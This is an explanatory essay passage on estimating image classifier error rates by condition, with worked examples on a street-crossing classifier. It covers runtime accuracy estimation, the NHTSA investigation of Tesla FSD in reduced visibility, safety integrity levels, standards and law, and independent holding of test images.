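Here is an invented example.

| Condition | Share of crops | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 75% | 2% | 150 |
| Dusk | 15% | 5% | 75 |
| Night | 10% | 20% | 200 |

The total is 425 errors per 10,000 crops, or 4.25%. Night supplies a tenth of the crops and 47% of the errors.

The shares of day, dusk and night have to come from the cameras in use. If the engineers pooled the results from 385 crops in each condition, they would get an error rate of 9%, but this gives the three conditions equal weight, which doesn't match any real street. The shares also change with the seasons. If a winter month is 45% day, 25% dusk and 30% night, the overall error rate rises to 8.15%.

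Crops may not be the best unit to count, since one person can appear in many of them. If the city cares about people crossing the road, it should count crossings in each condition and measure how often the classifier misses the person for the entire crossing.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose the classifier switches on a warning sign for drivers when it detects someone in the road. A false alarm is a nuisance, but missing a person could be fatal. The table below splits the same error rates into these two kinds and counts a missed person as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

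| Condition | People missed, share of crops | False alarms, share of crops | Harm per 100 crops in the condition | Harm weighted by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.5% | 1.5% | 26.5 | 19.9 |
| Dusk | 1% | 4% | 54 | 8.1 |
| Night | 10% | 10% | 510 | 51.0 |

If a missed person counts as 50 false alarms, night accounts for 65% of the harm. The figure of 50 is difficult to justify, but it barely affects this result. If a missed person counted as 500 false alarms, night's share would still be about 65%. The city can therefore agree that night is the main problem without agreeing on how many false alarms a missed pedestrian should count as.

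### Carrying the uncertainty through

If the engineers tested each condition on its own random sample of n_c labelled crops, the variance of the overall error rate is

Σ_c w_c² · e_c(1 − e_c) / n_c.

With 10,000 day crops, 385 dusk crops and 385 night crops, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the overall rate is between roughly 3.7% and 4.8%. At these sample sizes, one more labelled night crop reduces the variance about 100 times as much as one more day crop.

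This margin assumes that the shares are exact. Each percentage point of crops that moves from day to night adds 0.18 points to the estimated error rate. If night's share could be anywhere from 8% to 14%, the estimate could range from 3.9% to 5.0% for that reason alone.

Without night labels, the range is wider. Label-free estimates were often wrong by more than ten points on difficult shifts, so suppose the engineers can say only that the night error rate is between 10% and 35%. The overall rate is then between 3.25% and 5.75%, which may look tolerable only because night is a small part of the total. A pedestrian at night still faces an error rate between 10% and 35%, which is a good reason to set a limit for each condition as well as for the average.

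### Release, restrict, monitor or collect

Suppose the city allows an error rate of at most 3% overall and 10% in any single condition, counting only the answers the system acts on. The city is considering a monitor that rejects 40% of night crops, including three quarters of those the system gets wrong.

| Option | Errors, all conditions | Errors at night | Crops without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
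| Release everywhere | 4.25% | 20% | 0% |
| Switch off at night | 2.5% | No answers | 10% |
| Add the monitor at night | 2.9% | 8.3% | 4% |

The monitor appears to meet both limits, but the evidence is thin. It would accept 231 of the 385 labelled night crops, and with so few the night error rate could be as high as 12%. To bring that upper bound below 10%, the engineers would need about 1,000 accepted crops, which means labelling about 1,700 night crops. They would also have to choose the threshold on a separate set of crops. At 100,000 crops a night, the monitor would refuse 40,000, far more than a person could check, so the city would need a safe default for them, such as lighting the sign.

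Switching the classifier off at night restricts its operational design domain to day and dusk. This works only if the system can detect when conditions fall outside that domain. A clock and the height of the sun are enough to detect nightfall, and a light meter can also detect a dark storm at noon. Image brightness is a poor measure because the camera compensates for low light. The city must also decide what replaces the classifier at night, since drivers may have come to rely on the sign.

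Collecting night images and retraining the model with them could remove the need for a restriction. The night error rate would have to fall to 7.5% to bring the overall error rate down to 3%, and the engineers would need to test the new version on fresh night crops to find out whether it had.

### Updating the estimate during use

Exposure can change faster than anyone recalculates it. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating it continuously with a detector of unfamiliar images. They adapted event trees, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace the possible consequences of a fault. In the simplest tree, an image is either familiar or unfamiliar, and the model has a different probability of being right in each case.

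The detector makes mistakes, so the share of images it flags is not the share that are unfamiliar. If t is the share flagged, TPR is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags, and TNR is the share of familiar images that it passes, then

share unfamiliar = (t − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose tests show that a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar crops and 10% of familiar ones. If it flags 24% of the last 10,000 crops, the estimated share of unfamiliar crops is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. If the model makes errors on 2% of familiar crops and 20% of unfamiliar ones, its estimated current error rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 20%, or 5.6%.

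The calculation needs no labels during use, but measuring the model and the detector beforehand requires labelled unfamiliar images. Those images must resemble the unfamiliar images that arrive later. For example, if fog appears and the detector catches only 60% of foggy crops, it will flag 20% of all crops and the formula will put the unfamiliar share at 14%. The estimated error rate will then be 4.6%, while the true rate is 5.6%.

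Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues simulated streams of images from five datasets and varied how often unfamiliar images appeared. Their accuracy estimates were typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. When unfamiliar images were common, the estimates were much better than assuming that accuracy always matched validation accuracy, though a method that already had access to labelled unfamiliar images should easily beat that assumption. The estimates were usually no better than the assumption when unfamiliar images were rare.

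The method did worst where unfamiliar images varied in difficulty. A network that outlines polyps, growths in the bowel, succeeded on 87% of familiar test images and on 71%, 74% and 33% of images from three other collections, so no single figure for "unfamiliar" describes all three. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest splitting the branch for unfamiliar images by expected accuracy. The city could split it by condition, as in the table of day, dusk and night. Most of the tests also used batches of images that were entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar, and the errors were much larger in mixed batches.

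Each outcome of the polyp system was also assigned a cost. A correct detection cost $635 per patient and a missed polyp $6,735, while having a clinician check every case cost about $1,925 per patient. At these prices, using the network alone costs more than having a clinician check every case if the network misses more than about 21% of polyps. In the simulation, that happened when about 40% of images were unfamiliar. If the detector sent suspicious images to a clinician, the system remained cheaper than checking every case until about 90% of images were unfamiliar. The prices were illustrative, and when a high share of images was unfamiliar, the method substantially underestimated the cost of using the network alone.

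### The Tesla investigation

A street camera can follow a calendar, but a car may drive into fog or low sun within seconds, so it needs a way to detect when its cameras' view is no longer good enough. A US investigation of Tesla concerns this ability.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety agency, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD covering about 2.4 million vehicles. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

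On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for study. The alleged defect also became more specific, changing from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility in 2024 to a failure of the "degradation detection system" to detect that the view had deteriorated and warn the driver. Tesla introduced that system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021.

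NHTSA writes that the incident data "raise concerns" about this system. It reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It also reports that Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and that in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency has not determined that the vehicles have a safety defect. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, it must carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall.

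### What nine crashes cannot show

To calculate a failure rate in glare or fog from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, an evaluator also needs the number of miles driven in those conditions. For example, a hypothetical fleet might drive a billion miles and have nine crashes in reduced visibility and 99 in clear conditions. If 1% of the miles were in reduced visibility, the crash rate there would be nine times the rate in clear conditions (0.9 against 0.1 per million miles). If 10% were, it would be slightly lower than in clear conditions (0.09 against 0.11).

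The crash count is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, a car may send Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communication equipment.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Together they come close to specifying a separate estimate for each condition.

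| What an estimate would have to show for each condition | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Miles driven with FSD engaged | Monthly miles by driving mode and model, with no split by visibility |
| How far away the system detects and classifies objects | Both distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity where known |
| How often the detector notices a degraded view, and how often it raises a false alarm | Counts of right and wrong detections, the threshold, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data |
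| How much time the driver has after a warning | The intervals between the obstruction appearing, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover |

An evaluation can compare these detection distances with the distance the car needs to stop. At 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 109 metres to stop. If fog cuts the detection distance to 60 metres, a driver who waits for the system to show the obstacle will hit it. The system therefore has to warn the driver about the fog before it detects the obstacle. An alert immediately before a crash is of little use, even if a test would count it as a correct detection.

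Tesla should also split the counts of right and wrong detections by condition, which the letter doesn't explicitly require. Otherwise, good results in glare could hide a failure in fog.

A detector can catch most degraded views and still give mostly false alarms. If 1% of driving minutes have a degraded view, and a detector flags 90% of those minutes and 2% of the others, only about 31% of its alarms are correct. Drivers may start to ignore the alarms, and engineers may raise the threshold, which also removes some real warnings. NHTSA asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

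The investigation mostly excludes ordinary darkness. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote says headlights may clear darkness. An estimate of FSD's accuracy on unlit roads would therefore be separate evidence. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said the cameras have particular difficulty with small animals on dark roads.

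### Tesla's position

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The agency's summary of the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports Tesla's analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. An affected crash might still have happened, and with only nine cases, the share affected could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%. Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Testing that claim would require labelled glare images from the same cars on the same roads, processed with and without the new method.

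Tesla's public claims about FSD are much broader than any estimate for specific conditions in NHTSA's documents. NHTSA quotes a post by Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and one by Tesla that it can drive in whiteouts, and asks whether each is consistent with the system's tested capabilities. It also notes that Tesla says in smaller print on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

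Tesla was due to answer NHTSA's questions by 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In November Tesla began releasing version 15, and Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) quotes its claim of "25x better handling of safety critical cases". Tesla did not specify visibility conditions for this figure, and an average improvement of that size could come entirely from clear weather. For example, if failures in clear weather fell from 96 to 0 and failures in fog stayed at 4, the total would fall from 100 to 4, a 25-fold improvement.

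Adding every new crash to the count would also be a mistake. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, just before midnight, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

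### Lohn's argument from safety integrity levels

Many industries, including aviation, grade safety functions by how reliable they must be, and many call the grades safety integrity levels. Car makers use four levels, from A (roughly one failure in a million hours) to D (one in 100 million). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares safety integrity levels with the performance of image classifiers. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time made more than one error per hundred images, even on images from the same source as their training data.

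The difference grows when a system processes images continuously. A classifier that processes ten images a second gets through 36,000 an hour. It would need an accuracy of about 99.999997% to fail only once in a thousand hours, the rate allowed at the lowest aviation safety level. The lowest automotive level allows one failure in a million hours.

Lohn acknowledges that an integrity level is more than a tolerable failure rate, and that some standards do not assign probabilities to software errors. The conversion also counts every misread image as a system failure. If a network misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the same person in ten successive frames is about one in ten million. But if it always misses one pedestrian in five because of their dark clothing, it will still miss that pedestrian after ten frames. Evaluators therefore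 need error rates per person or per event, measured on video.

Designers can also lower the level that a component must meet. The automotive scheme combines three ratings: the severity of an injury, exposure to the situation, and controllability, meaning how easily someone can still avoid the harm. The worst rating on all three requires level D. Reducing exposure by one step, such as by keeping cars off snowy roads, lowers the requirement to C, and another step lowers it to B. Two level B components can together meet level D, but only if they fail independently, which two cameras looking into the same fog do not.

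Lohn's main point is that these rates must hold in the conditions where the system is used, so tests on familiar images cannot establish them. Detecting unfamiliar images helps if the system can then do something safe, such as handing control to a driver. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, so its makers have to know how well it performs on unfamiliar images. FSD can hand control to a driver, but the nine crashes suggest that this helps little if the warning comes too late.

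Lohn suggests a new kind of integrity level, with grades from "in-distribution" to "very far" out. Certifiers would estimate how often each grade occurs and set the performance required for it. This is exposure weighting, but with inputs grouped by distance from the training data instead of by named conditions. Distance is convenient when nobody can list the conditions, but it can be a poor guide to difficulty, as the plain backgrounds of the Caltech photographs showed. A named condition such as "wet road, no street lamp" is also easier to test and enforce than "somewhat out-of-distribution".

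Lohn also degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways at ten strengths and ran five networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though many small obstructions did more damage than one large one covering the same area. A gradual fall lets engineers estimate accuracy between tested strengths, but it does not help much in meeting integrity levels, because the error rates were already far too high on the original photographs.

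### What standards and law ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see into the sun. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce both known and unknown hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety work to AI components in vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. Label-free estimates fit best into the search for unknown hazards. Engineers can use a sudden fall in estimated accuracy on one stretch of road to decide where to collect images, but to show that a known hazard is acceptably rare, they need evidence of what the system actually did.

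Some rules prescribe the test itself. The US rule on automatic emergency braking adopted in 2024 includes night trials in which a car must stop without touching a pedestrian dummy. No accuracy estimate can replace that result. But a pass with one dummy on a dry track is weak evidence that the car would stop for someone in dark clothing on a wet road, so the engineers would still want estimates for the conditions that the trial leaves out.

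Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't mention estimates made without labels. A provider that relied on such an estimate would have to justify its assumptions for each condition, and the example of two worlds with identical unlabelled data shows how hard that is. An estimate from a small labelled sample would be much easier to defend.

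### Who should hold the test images

An estimate loses its value if developers tune the model to the test, which they can do without cheating. Suppose 20 versions of the street classifier all have a true night error rate of 20%, and the engineers test each on the same 385 night crops and release the best. If the versions fail on largely different crops, the winner's measured error rate will average about 16% by luck alone. The difference is smaller if the versions mostly make the same mistakes.

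Repeatedly tuning models to the same test set does not always inflate their scores much. Recht and colleagues concluded that years of tuning to ImageNet's test set did not explain why models scored lower on their new one. But ImageNet's test set has many thousands of images. A safety test for one rare condition may have only a few hundred, so tuning to it could inflate scores more.

The simplest protection is to have someone who doesn't benefit from a good score, such as the city or an independent laboratory, hold the final test images. The developer can know the conditions and how the holder defines them, and can have a separate set of labelled images for development. The holder runs the finished model, reports an error rate and margin for each condition, and limits the number of attempts. All images from the same clip should go in either the development set or the test set.

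The holder of the test images can keep them hidden from the developer by running the model on its own computers. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, the developer receives the images in every test, so the holder needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep them or new images for the next test.

Keeping the test images secret makes failures harder to diagnose, because developers who see only "20% errors at night" can't tell whether the cause is glare, blur or parking meters. Once the decision is final, the holder can share the failed images and replace them with new ones, which is necessary anyway because lamps, cameras and clothing change. Testing on a few hundred newly labelled crops from recent nights before each release would reduce the risk that the model has been tuned to the test and the risk that the test no longer resembles the city's streets.
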